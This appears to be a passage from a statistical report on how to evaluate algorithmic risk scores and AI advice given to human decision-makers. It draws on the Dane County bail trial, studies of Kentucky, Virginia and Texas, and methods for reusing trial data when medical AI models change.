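algorithm alone − human alone = (2u − 150) ÷ 1,000

Past decisions alone put this between −0.15 and +0.15. The second arm narrows the range. Each arm has 750 people whom the algorithm would release, and random assignment makes these two groups similar, so about the same number in each would reoffend if released.

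| | Known to reoffend | Known not to reoffend | Would-be reoffenders among the 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation hidden** | 100 | 500 | 100 to 250 |
| **Recommendation shown** | 110 | 540 | 110 to 210 |
| **Both arms together** | | | 110 to 210 |

Judges deciding without the recommendation released 100 of these would-be reoffenders, so u is between 10 and 110. The algorithm's risk minus the risk of the judges alone is therefore between −0.13 and +0.07.

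For judges who saw the recommendation, the outcomes of 100 people are unknown, and anywhere from none to all of them would reoffend. The algorithm would also detain 70 people whom these judges released. It would be right about 30 of them and wrong about 40, so it would make 10 more mistakes than the judges did about these 70 people. The algorithm's risk minus the judges' is therefore between −0.09 and +0.11. Both limits are 0.04 higher than in the comparison with judges alone, because the recommendation lowered the judges' risk by 0.04.

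Neither range shows whether the algorithm would do better. The ranges also leave out sampling error, which is considerable with 1,000 cases per arm. Ben-Michael and colleagues widen each range at both ends to allow for it. With simple averages, the first range becomes about −0.18 to +0.13.

The trial also puts limits on the risk of each way of deciding by itself.

| | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
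|---|---|---|
| **Human alone** | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| **Human with algorithm** | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| **Algorithm alone** | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The risks in the first two rows can't vary independently. If the human-alone risk is really 0.30, the human-with-algorithm risk is 0.26, apart from sampling error. So the large overlap between the rows doesn't mean that the trial showed nothing.

### Why disagreement widens the range

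The distance between the upper and lower limits is

(1 + l) × (A − B − C)

where A is the share of all cases in which the algorithm recommends release. B is the share in which it recommends release, the judge releases the person, and the person reoffends, and C is the same for people who do not reoffend. Researchers take B and C from whichever arm has the larger figure. In the example, the distance is 2 × (0.75 − 0.11 − 0.54) = 0.20.

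The distance would be zero if judges had released all 750 people whom the algorithm would release, because every relevant outcome would then be on record. It grows as judges detain more of those people. It doesn't grow when judges release people whom the algorithm would detain, because those people's outcomes are on record. A trial therefore provides more information about an algorithm that is harsher than the judges than about a more lenient one.

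The method works for any algorithm whose recommendations researchers can compute from the files, even one not used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues apply it to a large language model and to a rule of never imposing cash bail. In the example, a rule that released everyone would disagree with the judges about all 300 people they detained without seeing the recommendation, so its risk minus theirs could be anything from −0.30 to +0.24. Researchers also can't learn from the trial how judges would respond to another algorithm's advice, since the judges never saw it.

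Information from the files can narrow the range. Suppose 375 of the 750 people are younger arrestees and 375 are older, and the numbers known not to reoffend are as follows.

| | Younger | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation hidden** | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| **Recommendation shown** | 300 | 240 | 540 |
| **Larger figure in each group** | 300 | 250 | 550 |

At least 550, rather than 540, of the 750 would not reoffend, so at most 200 would. The upper limit for the comparison with the judges alone falls from +0.07 to +0.05.

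If the data are split so finely that each group has only a handful of cases, the larger of two figures is often larger by luck, and the range becomes too narrow. Ben-Michael and colleagues use models to predict which arm gives the tighter limit for each kind of file. These models have to be reasonably accurate even in a randomised trial, because knowing the assignment probabilities is not enough to tell which arm to use.

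The limits can also reveal problems with a trial. If one arm showed that at least 100 of the 750 would reoffend and the other showed that at most 90 would, both could not be true of the same kind of people. Unless the gap was small enough to be due to chance, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps staff didn't follow the random assignment, or arrestees learned their scores and behaved differently. Limits that don't contradict each other are weaker evidence that the trial was sound, because these faults don't always produce a contradiction.

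### Testing different views of the two errors

The court may not agree on l, so Ben-Michael and colleagues repeat the analysis for many values. For each value, they test the hypothesis that judges do at least as well without the recommendation, and then the hypothesis that they do at least as well with it. Rejecting the first favours showing the recommendation, and rejecting the second favours hiding it. If neither is rejected, the trial is inconclusive for that value.

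In the example, the estimated change of −0.01 − 0.03l favours showing the recommendation whatever l is. But with 1,000 cases per arm, the estimate isn't statistically significant for any l. With 5,200 cases per arm and the same proportions, it would be significant for every l above about 0.06. The result would then be inconclusive only for someone who thought a new crime more than 16 times as bad as an unnecessary detention.

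For the algorithm alone, the test uses the limits. Researchers conclude that judges do better only if the lower limit is significantly above zero, and that the algorithm does better only if the upper limit is significantly below zero. The limits against the judges alone are

−0.04 − 0.09l and 0.06 + 0.01l

The first is negative and the second is positive for every l, so no weighting of the two errors would settle this comparison. A larger trial would not settle it, because the uncertainty comes from outcomes that nobody observed.

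### When to show the recommendation

Recommendations may help in some cases and do harm in others, so a court could show them selectively. Researchers can estimate how showing the recommendation changes the risk for each kind of case, because random assignment also balances the trial's arms within each kind. The best rule is to show the recommendation only for the kinds of case where it lowers the risk.

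The rule for when to show a recommendation can depend on what it recommends. In the example, showing recommendations to release changes the total loss from errors by 10 − 40l per 1,000 cases, and showing recommendations to detain changes it by −20 + 10l.

| l | Showing recommendations to release | Showing recommendations to detain | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | +2 | −18 | Show only recommendations to detain |
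| **1** | −30 | −10 | Show all |
| **3** | −110 | +10 | Show only recommendations to release |

The release recommendations lead judges to release 10 more people who reoffend, so a court that worries most about crime would hide them. It would instead hide the detention recommendations if it worried most about unnecessary detention.

Such estimates are less certain than the overall result. At l = 1, the −10 for recommendations to detain has a standard error of about 13, so the true effect could easily be harmful. Researchers are more likely to be misled when they compare many rules, since some will look good by luck. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the expected loss from choosing the wrong rule shrinks as the trial gets larger and grows with the complexity of the rules considered. For Dane County, they considered only rules based on the three risk scores. In one version, raising a score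 could never switch the rule from "show" to "hide", and in a second, it could never switch the rule from "hide" to "show".

Hiding recommendations selectively also changes what a judge can infer from a missing one. In the trial, a judge could infer nothing about what the algorithm had recommended, because recommendations were withheld at random. If the court shows only recommendations to release, a judge who sees none can infer that the algorithm recommended detention. The court would have to test the rule itself to find out how judges react.

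*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested something similar with 259 clinicians. Some saw every AI prediction, while others saw a selection that left out many of the potentially harmful ones. This reduced the overall damage from wrong advice but increased false negatives. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and made some deliberate mistakes so the selection would be more realistic. A hospital couldn't use true diagnoses to make this choice for live patients, so its own rule might work less well.

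### When to follow the recommendation

A court could instead let the algorithm decide some kinds of case and leave the rest to judges working without it. This is harder to evaluate because researchers can only put bounds on how well the algorithm would perform. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a cautious rule that follows the algorithm only where it would do better than the judge even in the worst case within those bounds.

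Per 1,000 cases, the judges released 100 people despite recommendations to detain them, so these people's outcomes are on record. Detaining them would have prevented 50 crimes and added 50 unnecessary detentions. If an unnecessary detention counts l times as much as a crime, the total loss would have changed by −50 + 50l, so following the recommendations would have been better if l is below 1.

Following the recommendations to release would free 150 people whom the judges detained. In the worst case, 110 of them would reoffend and 40 would not, which would change the total loss by 110 − 40l. Following the recommendations is therefore certain to reduce the loss only if l is above 2.75. For values of l between 1 and 2.75, the cautious rule leaves every case to the judge.

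This approach favors the judge's decisions when the data are inconclusive, and a court might reasonably object. At l = 1, following recommendations to release could raise the risk by as much as 0.07 or lower it by as much as 0.13. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention minimax regret as an alternative, which means choosing the option whose largest possible mistake is smallest. By that standard, the court should follow these recommendations, because its largest possible mistake is 0.07 if it follows them and 0.13 if it ignores them. The two rules use the same data but differ in whether a new way of deciding must be shown to be better than the old one.

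### If chance did not decide who saw the recommendation

Researchers can use the same formulas on ordinary records if they assume that whether the judge saw a recommendation was as good as random among cases with the same recorded characteristics. The judge's decisions can still depend on unrecorded information.

The assumption might hold if a clerk prepared risk scores only when there was time and the records show how busy each day was. It would fail if judges asked for a score whenever a case seemed difficult. Difficult cases would then be more common among those with a recommendation, and what made them seem difficult may not be in the file.

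The court in the example could not safely use last year's 1,000 decisions in place of the trial's comparison group, because the main result depends on both groups having the same share of people who would not reoffend. If that share was three percentage points higher this year, judges would release 30 more of these people because there were 30 more of them. The number of false positives would be the same in both years, yet the formula would show a fall of 0.03. Adjusting for differences in the files would help only if the files recorded what had changed.

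Researchers also have to estimate the probability that a judge saw the recommendation, because nobody set it. Errors in that probability can bias the doubly robust estimate if the models of decisions and reoffending are also wrong. Even good models can't correct for unrecorded differences between cases where the judge saw the recommendation and cases where the judge didn't. If judges always see a recommendation for a certain kind of case, the records contain no cases of that kind decided without one for comparison.

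When no decision-maker saw the recommendations, researchers can still calculate upper and lower limits on the difference in performance between the algorithm and humans deciding alone, but they have no second trial arm to narrow those limits. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this for 3,521 sentencing cases from Pennsylvania. In 27% of the cases, the algorithm predicted no rearrest but the judge sent the person to prison or jail. If both kinds of error count equally, the limits are therefore 0.53 apart, and the range includes zero.

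## Bail algorithms in use: a randomised trial and natural experiments

As far as Imai and colleagues know, the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was the first to test how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' real decisions by randomising the cases in which they saw it. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which researchers developed with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. The assessment does not use race or sex. It scores the risks of missing court and of a new crime from 1 to 6, but gives only a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each county writes its own formula for turning these results into a recommendation.

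In Dane County, a court commissioner runs the first hearing, and Commissioner Jason Hanson heard the great majority of cases in the trial. Hearings lasted three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 arrestees in an afternoon, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report to the county. A prosecutor and a public defender could speak at each hearing.

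Court staff printed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them in even-numbered cases, while their software blocked printing in odd-numbered ones. The researchers chose this rule partly because everyone in the courtroom could see the case number and would notice a missing printout. They enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each for two years.

### More agreement, but no clear gain in accuracy

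Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, using only each arrestee's first case. Their paper came out in 2025, after the county had its final report, but uses the smaller interim data set. They present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

The commissioner went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and in those cases the recommendation was usually harsher than the commissioner's decision. Seeing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it very probably changed some decisions.

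The totals hide this change. The table uses counts that Imai and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the same data.

| | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| **All cases** | 943 | 948 |
| **Cash bail** | 238 | 243 |
| **Signature bond** | 705 | 705 |
| **Signature bond, then a new crime** | 211 | 202 |
| **Signature bond, no new crime** | 494 | 503 |
| **Signature bond, then a missed court date** | 218 | 221 |
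| **Signature bond, no missed court date** | 487 | 484 |

The commissioner granted 705 signature bonds in each arm, so the printout must mostly have changed who got them. The formula from the previous section can test whether the new choices were better. For new crimes, there were 10.7 fewer false negatives per 1,000 cases with the printout and 6.7 more true negatives, which means 6.7 fewer false positives. The total is about 17 fewer errors per 1,000 cases if both kinds count equally, but the 95% interval runs from 90 fewer to 55 more. For missed court dates, the estimate is 8 more errors, with an interval from 66 fewer to 81 more.

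Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for differences between the cases, likewise find no significant effect on errors of either kind, overall or among men, women, white arrestees or non-white arrestees.

This is weak evidence that the tool was useless. Suppose the extra agreement was the only change in the commissioner's decisions, and all of those 5.6 decisions per 100 corrected a mistake. The error rate would fall by 5.6 points, and a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that.

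### The tool alone and a language model

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits on how the tool would have performed alone. Even within those limits, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did, both overall and among men and non-white arrestees analysed separately. The rates of false negatives generally did not differ significantly.

Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the tool classifies arrestees less accurately than the commissioner. For all arrestees together, the data support this only if a false positive counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative (l ≥ 1.78, the threshold given earlier). Someone who thinks an unnecessary cash bail is as bad as a new crime, or less bad, could not tell from these data whether the tool or the commissioner was better, although no value of l they tested favoured the tool. Among non-white arrestees,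 however, the tool alone made significantly more errors in total than the commissioner.

The result for the tool alone may be partly due to the threshold in the county's formula, so it might not hold in a county with a more lenient formula.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta. They gave it the same information about each arrestee that the Public Safety Assessment uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices were also harsher than the commissioner's, with substantially more false positives overall and in every group they examined. The differences in false negatives were again generally not significant.

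The test used Llama 3, which is far behind current models, with one prompt and no training on past bail outcomes. A newer model might do better, but it would still have no information about the arrest beyond the tool's few inputs, whereas the commissioner had the police account and could question the lawyers.

The researchers then looked for cases in which the printout was worth showing. The best rule they found was to show it only when an arrestee had the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime. Compared with never showing the printout, this would prevent about one error per 100 cases. A similar rule for when to follow the tool's recommendation would prevent only 0.4 errors per 100 cases in the worst case.

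### The final report to the county

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the complete data in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* and reached a similar conclusion about decisions. They found modest but statistically significant changes in the direction the tool recommended. The table shows decisions for arrestees who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime.

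| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Cash bail above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Printout hidden** | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| **Printout shown** | 45% | 30% | 25% |

Most of the change was a shift from signature bonds to small amounts of cash bail. There was new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or their measures of racial fairness.

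They offer two explanations and call both uncertain. One is that the tool did not sort arrestees well by risk. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. This comparison may understate how well the tool predicts. If the commissioner released high-scoring arrestees mainly when there was good reason to trust them, those released would be less likely to miss court than high scorers in general.

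Similar tools have been moderately accurate elsewhere. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, cites AUROC figures of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including this one. Tools in this range are better than guessing, but they often rank a person who will offend below one who won't.

The other explanation is that bail made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if they had to pay something like a small cash bail. The rest would behave the same way under either decision. The 5% are the "preventable" cases described earlier. Estimating their share requires assumptions about how people given one decision compare with people given the other.

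If the figure is roughly right, the trial had little chance of finding a fall in crime. Among arrestees with a score of 5, the printout led the commissioner to withhold signature bonds from about 13 in every 100. If cash bail would deter 5% of those 13, this would prevent less than one crime per 100 arrestees. The commissioner could also have become much better at recognising who would offend without the crime rate changing much. The nearly equal rates of 27% and 28% therefore don't settle whether the printout improved decisions as judged by the baseline outcome, Y(0). Ben-Michael and colleagues' method addresses that question, but they applied it only to the interim data.

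A low deterrent effect also makes a correct decision worth less. In the interim data, about 30% of people who received a signature bond without the printout committed a new crime. If 30% of all arrestees would do so, and cash bail could deter only 5% of all arrestees, then cash bail would prevent a crime by about one in six of the people for whom Y(0) makes it the correct decision. Requiring money from the other five would not reduce crime unless they couldn't pay and stayed in jail.

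The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the tool predicts poorly, the county could look for a better one. If bail rarely changes what people do, even perfect predictions would not help much unless the court had a more effective option, such as better support for getting people to court.

### One commissioner, and a score that everyone heard

Because Hanson heard most of the cases, the trial mainly shows how one person used the tool. The standard errors account for the number of cases, but not for how differently another commissioner might have responded. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and some did better, so the trial's result could depend heavily on who heard the cases.

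Hanson also told the researchers that with experience he could partly guess what the tool would have shown in cases without a printout, so the trial may understate the tool's effect. Greiner and colleagues raise a related problem: when someone was arrested more than once, Hanson might remember the earlier printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this second problem by using only first arrests, but Hanson could still have learned from other people's printouts to guess what the tool would show.

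He told the researchers, "It's the best tool I have," and said he would be astonished if it had no effect on outcomes. A court that evaluated the tool by its users' opinions would have judged it a success.

His account of how he used the printout also makes the results harder to interpret. He looked first at the score for missing court and the past absences behind it, then checked for pending cases, which the prosecutor did not always know about. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it rested on evidence. The trial therefore tests the whole printout, including a more thorough search of criminal records, and can't separate the benefit of the algorithm from that of the search. His emphasis on missed court dates fits Wisconsin law, which limits bail to the amount needed to make sure the arrestee appears, but the main published results concern new crimes.

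Assigning cases by odd and even numbers is less of a worry. A clerk gave out the numbers in sequence, nobody else knew which number was coming next, and officials could not think of a way to manipulate them to steer an arrestee into a preferred arm. The two arms also had similar recorded characteristics.

A more serious question is whether the printout affected outcomes only through the commissioner's decision, as Ben-Michael and colleagues' method assumes. Both lawyers got a copy, and Hanson often encouraged them to refer to it or explain why they disagreed with it. If this only changed their arguments and, through them, his decision, the assumption still holds, but the trial then measures the effect of giving the score to the commissioner and both lawyers rather than to the commissioner alone.

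Hanson announced decisions with the arrestee in the room. He ordinarily mentioned the tool's results, and if he forgot, court staff often brought them up. Arrestees therefore routinely heard about the results, which single-blinding should prevent. Nobody knows whether this changed anyone's behaviour.

The printout could also affect outcomes through supervision. When the commissioner referred someone for supervision before trial, he rarely specified how strict it should be. The county's pretrial office used the level the tool recommended if the case had a printout, and its own judgement if it did not. Two similar people with the same signature bond could get different supervision because they were in different arms of the trial.

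The previous section's formula requires the share of people who would not offend on a signature bond to be the same in both arms. If supervision changes that share, the formula can give the wrong number of errors. In an invented example, the commissioner makes the same decisions in both arms and grants 750 signature bonds per 1,000 cases. Without the printout, 225 of these people offend. With it, better supervision stops 15 of them from offending, which means 15 fewer false negatives and 15 more true negatives. The formula then gives 15 fewer false positives as well, so the commissioner appears to have made 30 fewer errors even though the decisions were the same.

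If the tool's supervision levels were worse than the pretrial office's own choices, the bias would go the other way. Crime rates were almost the same in both arms, so a large direct effect is unlikely unless something else cancelled it out. The comparison of crime rates in the final report does not depend on the assumption, because it measures the combined effect of everything that came with the printout. A future trial could separate the two effects by using one supervision rule in both arms and by not mentioning the score in front of the arrestee.

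### Kentucky: adding a recommendation to a risk score

Other evidence comes from natural experiments, in which researchers study a change they did not arrange that affected some cases but not other, similar ones. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011. The state already rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and its method of calculating risk did not change. The new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The data covered about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

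About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges granted bail without requiring money in only 32% of all cases. After the law, the rate of lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of roughly half.

The law also made judges consider the risk rating, which they had previously been free to ignore, and this change could confuse the result. To allow for this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above each cut-off between risk levels. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, those just below received lenient bail.

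| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Low to moderate** | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| **Moderate to high** | 6.5 | 12.7 |

When the law introduced a recommendation on one side of the upper cut-off, the gap there grew by 6.2 points. At the lower cut-off, defendants on both sides got the same recommendation, so any growth in the gap should come from more judges hearing the risk rating. That gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. The first figure is about 80% of the second, which suggests that judges already heard the rating in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation had an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points. High-risk defendants just above the upper cut-off received lenient bail 16% of the time, so this is the 30–40% increase mentioned at the beginning.

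As a further check, Albright looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge would hardly need a rating to see that they were low-risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points from 66%.

These results fit Albright's explanation that a recommendation protects judges from blame, but they can't rule out others. The state legislature made the recommendation, so judges may have been deferring to the law. Following it was also slightly less trouble, because judges had to give a reason for overriding it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The study doesn't cover missed court dates or new arrests, so it doesn't show whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones. Judges had access to the risk rating in every comparison, so none shows how judges decide without an algorithm.

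### Virginia: judges who went easy on the young

Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing, where judges have to consider punishment as well as the risk of another crime. In the early 2000s, Virginia began using a risk score to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for some nonviolent offenders. In their 2019 working paper, they first compared people just on either side of the score's cut-off. Those who just qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Because the two groups had nearly the same risk, the difference shows that judges paid attention to the recommendation. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for one.

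To test whether introducing the score made sentencing better overall, which the comparison at the cut-off can't show, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes over time for offenders who were eligible for risk assessment with changes for those who were not. Sentences became longer for high scorers and shorter for low scorers, with almost no change in total incarceration. If judges had locked up the more dangerous offenders in place of the less dangerous ones, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

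Age helps explain why reoffending did not clearly fall. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher risk scores, but judges have long been lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. Introducing risk assessment raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

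The disappointing result may partly reflect judges' other aims rather than mistakes about who was dangerous, since some judges knowingly accepted a higher risk of reoffending to spare young people from prison. Future crime was also hard to predict. Even a new model that the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The researchers can't determine exactly how much of the failure came from judges' other aims and how much from weak predictions. Their estimate of the score's overall effect also assumes that, without the score, eligible and ineligible offenders would have followed similar trends.

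### Texas: an effect that lasted two months

On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, went from using no research-based risk score to assigning one to more than three-quarters of the people it booked into jail. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked shortly before and after that date. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5%, and detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

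This study comes closer than the Kentucky one to comparing decisions made by people alone with decisions made with an algorithm. The comparison is valid if nothing else changed on the same day. The county had not advertised the date, and people booked just before it resembled those booked just after. In the 2018 working paper, Sloan and colleagues also repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates when no such change took place. The estimated effect on release was larger than 98% of the estimates for those dates.

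The working paper also reports no increase in violent offending before trial and some fragile evidence of a small increase in nonviolent offending. Release seemed to increase mainly for poorer defendants, who are least able to pay for a bond, though the difference between them and other defendants could be due to chance.

The study cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of other things introduced with it. Pretrial officers often added their own recommendation, and judges and staff received training at about the same time. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges may have paid attention to the scores while the training was fresh and then lost interest. The design is also poorly suited to measuring how the effect changed over time, because the further a case is from the starting date, the more other things may have changed too. Sloan and colleagues note that Stevenson's earlier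 study of Kentucky also found effects that faded. Stevenson's study reported increases in missed court dates and crime before trial, the outcomes that Albright's paper leaves out.

Evaluators in Travis County who stopped after six weeks would have mistaken a brief reform for a lasting one. Dane County's trial ran for 30 months, so its average depends less on early enthusiasm, but that average could still hide a strong early effect that later weakened.

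### How far the findings generalise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from a wider set of studies that algorithmic advice has had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The results from Dane County and Travis County fit that conclusion, as does the unchanged incarceration total in Virginia. Kentucky fits less well, since lenient bail rose by 15 points, which is a large effect. This may be because Kentucky's legislature told judges what to do with scores they already had, and set the cut-off so that the recommendations were much more lenient than the judges' own decisions had been.

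The review relies on targeted searches, so it may have missed studies, and nearly all of its evidence comes from the United States. Most of the tested tools add up points for a few facts about a person, weighted using conventional statistics or earlier research. The only advanced machine-learning system that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in real use for predicting crime was at Pennsylvania's parole board. Research on bail and sentencing has therefore mostly measured how judges respond to simple scores. Judges might respond differently to a system that predicted much better or could explain its reasoning in a conversation.

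## Applying an old trial to a changed algorithm

A bail score that adds up points can stay the same for years, but many newer algorithms change faster than anyone can test them. Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that developers can update a sepsis algorithm weekly and a generative model daily, so a tool may have changed by the time a hospital finishes testing it.

Regulators may allow such changes without a new trial. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a medical device can describe planned changes in advance, explain how it will check them, and then make them without a new application each time. But doctors could still make worse decisions with the new version, even if it is more accurate.

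In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to sort objects with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also get the right answer without the AI but earned nothing for it, so they did well only by learning which objects the AI got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a version that was right 85% of the time but made new kinds of mistakes. They did worse than workers who kept the old version, because they had to learn which objects the new version got wrong.

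A more accurate version of an algorithm may also improve its predictions where they do little good. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with four equally common groups of patients. Doctors already watch one group closely because its risk is obvious, so alerts for that group save few lives. A model that alerts for this group and one other makes correct predictions for 62.5% of patients, and 48% of patients survive. Alerting instead for the three groups whose risk is less obvious lowers accuracy to 47.5% but raises survival to 71%.

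### Reusing cases where the versions agree

If a hospital kept the data from its old trial, researchers can run the new version of the algorithm on that data and compare its recommendations with the old ones. The simplest method assumes that the same recommendation for the same patient leads to the same outcome, whichever version it came from.

Suppose a hospital tested an algorithm that alerts doctors to possible blood clots in the lungs. Of 1,000 patients whose doctors had the algorithm, 800 recovered. A new version of the algorithm gives the same output as the old one for 900 of these patients, 730 of whom recovered. Nobody knows how the other 100 would have done with the new version. If none of them had recovered, its success rate would be 0.73, and if all of them had, it would be 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the old version.

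The trial's control arm, in which doctors got no alerts, can narrow this range. Suppose that the old version alerts for 60 of the 100 patients and the new version does not, and that 45 of 60 similar patients in the control arm recovered. Only the outcomes of the 40 patients with a new alert remain unknown, so the range is 0.775 to 0.815.

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, make the same assumption but recruit new patients to fill the gap. In their main design, a model flags high-risk patients, and chance decides which of them get an extra intervention. The effect of the intervention among patients flagged by the new version is

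c × effect among patients both versions flag + (1 − c) × effect among patients only the new version flags

where c is the share of the new version's flagged patients whom the old version also flagged. The old trial provides the first effect, so the new trial mainly has to measure the second.

Nercessian and colleagues simulated a trial of extra MRI scans for women whom a model called Mirai puts at high risk of breast cancer. A trial from scratch would need 20,392 women. An earlier model had flagged 46.6% of the mammograms that Mirai put in the riskiest 5%, so a completed trial of that model could supply 9,503 of those women, leaving 10,889 to recruit. The overlap with a model that predicted breast density instead of cancer was only 2.5%.

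Overall agreement can make two versions of an algorithm look more alike than they are. If each version flags 5% of patients for the scan, and 46.6% of the patients flagged by one are also flagged by the other, the versions agree on about 95% of all patients but on fewer than half of those flagged.

Reusing the data also requires similar patients, the same outcome measure and the same care after a flag. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of doctors starting to offer high-risk women tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Fewer flagged women would then develop cancer than in the old trial. Clinicians must also follow the advice of both versions equally, which is harder to guarantee.

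### The same alert from a less trusted model

Suppose a hospital tested one algorithm that alerts for every patient and another that never alerts. Any future version would agree with one of the two on each patient, so under the simple assumption, the hospital could calculate exactly how well every future version would work. Chen and Oberst use this example to show that the assumption is flawed, because doctors would soon ignore alerts that appear for every patient. Their response to those alerts would be weak evidence of how they would respond to reliable ones. Raji and Liu cite evidence from sepsis care that even a small number of bad predictions can make clinicians tired of alerts.

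Chen and Oberst therefore let the outcome depend on the model's overall performance, such as its accuracy, as well as on its recommendation. They make three main assumptions:

1. The same recommendation for the same patient leads to an outcome at least as good if it comes from a better-performing model.
2. One recommendation is neutral, such as giving no alert. Doctors then act as if they had no algorithm, so the model's performance makes no difference.
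3. The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

The table applies these assumptions to the blood-clot example and gives the number of patients who would recover with the new version.

| Patients | Same response to both versions | New version more accurate | New version less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **700 with no alert from either** | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| **60 with an alert from the old version only** | 45 | 45 | 45 |
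| **200 with an alert from both** | 130 | 130 to 200 | 0 to 130 |
| **40 with an alert from the new version only** | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 40 |
| **All 1,000** | 775 to 815 | 775 to 885 | 645 to 815 |

If the new version is more accurate, the 200 patients with an alert from both should do at least as well as before, but the old trial can't show how much better. If the hospital had also tested a model more accurate than the new version, and 150 of these 200 patients had recovered with it, the upper total would be 835 instead of 885. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models with different levels of reasonable performance. They also prove that their limits are as narrow as their assumptions allow.

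Testing several models also lets researchers check the first assumption. They look at patients for whom two models made the same recommendation. If those patients did worse with the better-performing model, the assumption is false. To check the second assumption, researchers can compare patients for whom a model raised no alert to similar patients in the control arm. A difference might mean that doctors take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

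The method can identify a better model even when that model is less accurate. In the example with four groups of patients, suppose the hospital had tested two models that between them gave alerts for the three less obvious groups. Using Chen and Oberst's invented figures, survival would then be between 70% and 83% with the less accurate new model and between 36% and 63% with the more accurate one. The hospital could choose the less accurate model without another trial if the assumptions hold and the old trial was large enough.

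### When trust does harm

Doctors who trust an algorithm more are also more likely to follow its wrong advice, which can hurt patients. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that better model performance helps patients when a prediction is right and hurts them when it is wrong. They measure performance separately for different kinds of patient, since doctors may learn where a model does well.

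They also assume what they call counterfactual correctness, that a right prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as a wrong one would for the same person. To use this assumption, researchers need to know the true answer for the people in the old trial, such as each patient's actual diagnosis.

Their main example is a patient with pneumonia. Precision here is the share of a model's positive findings in similar patients that are correct. The survival figures are invented to complete the example.

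| Model | Precision | Suggested diagnosis | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested model A** | 0.1 | Bronchitis | 75% |
| **Tested model B** | 0.8 | Pneumonia | 85% |
| **Tested model C** | 0.9 | Pneumonia | 88% |
| **New model** | 0.7 | Pneumonia | Unknown |

The new model correctly suggests pneumonia, but doctors should trust it less than they trust model B, so survival should be at most 85%. Model C gives a looser upper limit of 88%. Chen and Oberst's method would leave the lower limit at zero, because no tested model with lower precision suggested pneumonia. But model A's diagnosis was wrong, and survival should be at least as high with a right diagnosis as with a wrong one, which raises the lower limit to 75%.

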